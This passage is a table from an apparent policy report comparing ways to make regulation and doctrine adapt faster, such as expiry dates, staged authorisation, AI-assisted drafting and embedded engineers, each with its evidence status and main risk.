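| Delegated authority | Decide | Tried; CISA shortened deadlines before it had a new rule | Experts hear of the decision too late |
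| Revising chapter by chapter | Write | Proposal, supported here only by arithmetic | Chapters contradict one another |
| Expiry dates | Write | In use in Utah, too recently to judge | A safety rule lapses with no replacement |
| Drafting with AI | Write | Tried by the US Army, with no measured saving | Invented sources and outdated doctrine |
| Staged authorisation | Build capacity | Tried in Utah, with no serious incidents reported in the first three months | Small trials miss rare harm |
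| Pre-agreed change plans | Build capacity | In use at the FDA | They cover only changes that somebody foresaw |
| Embedded engineers | Change practice | Used in Ukraine; Sweeney's version is a proposal | Solutions stay in one unit |
| Lessons between peers | Change practice | Used informally in several wars | Mistakes spread along with the lesson |
| Finkel's four kinds of flexibility | Change practice | Historical cases | Spare capacity is an easy target for cuts |
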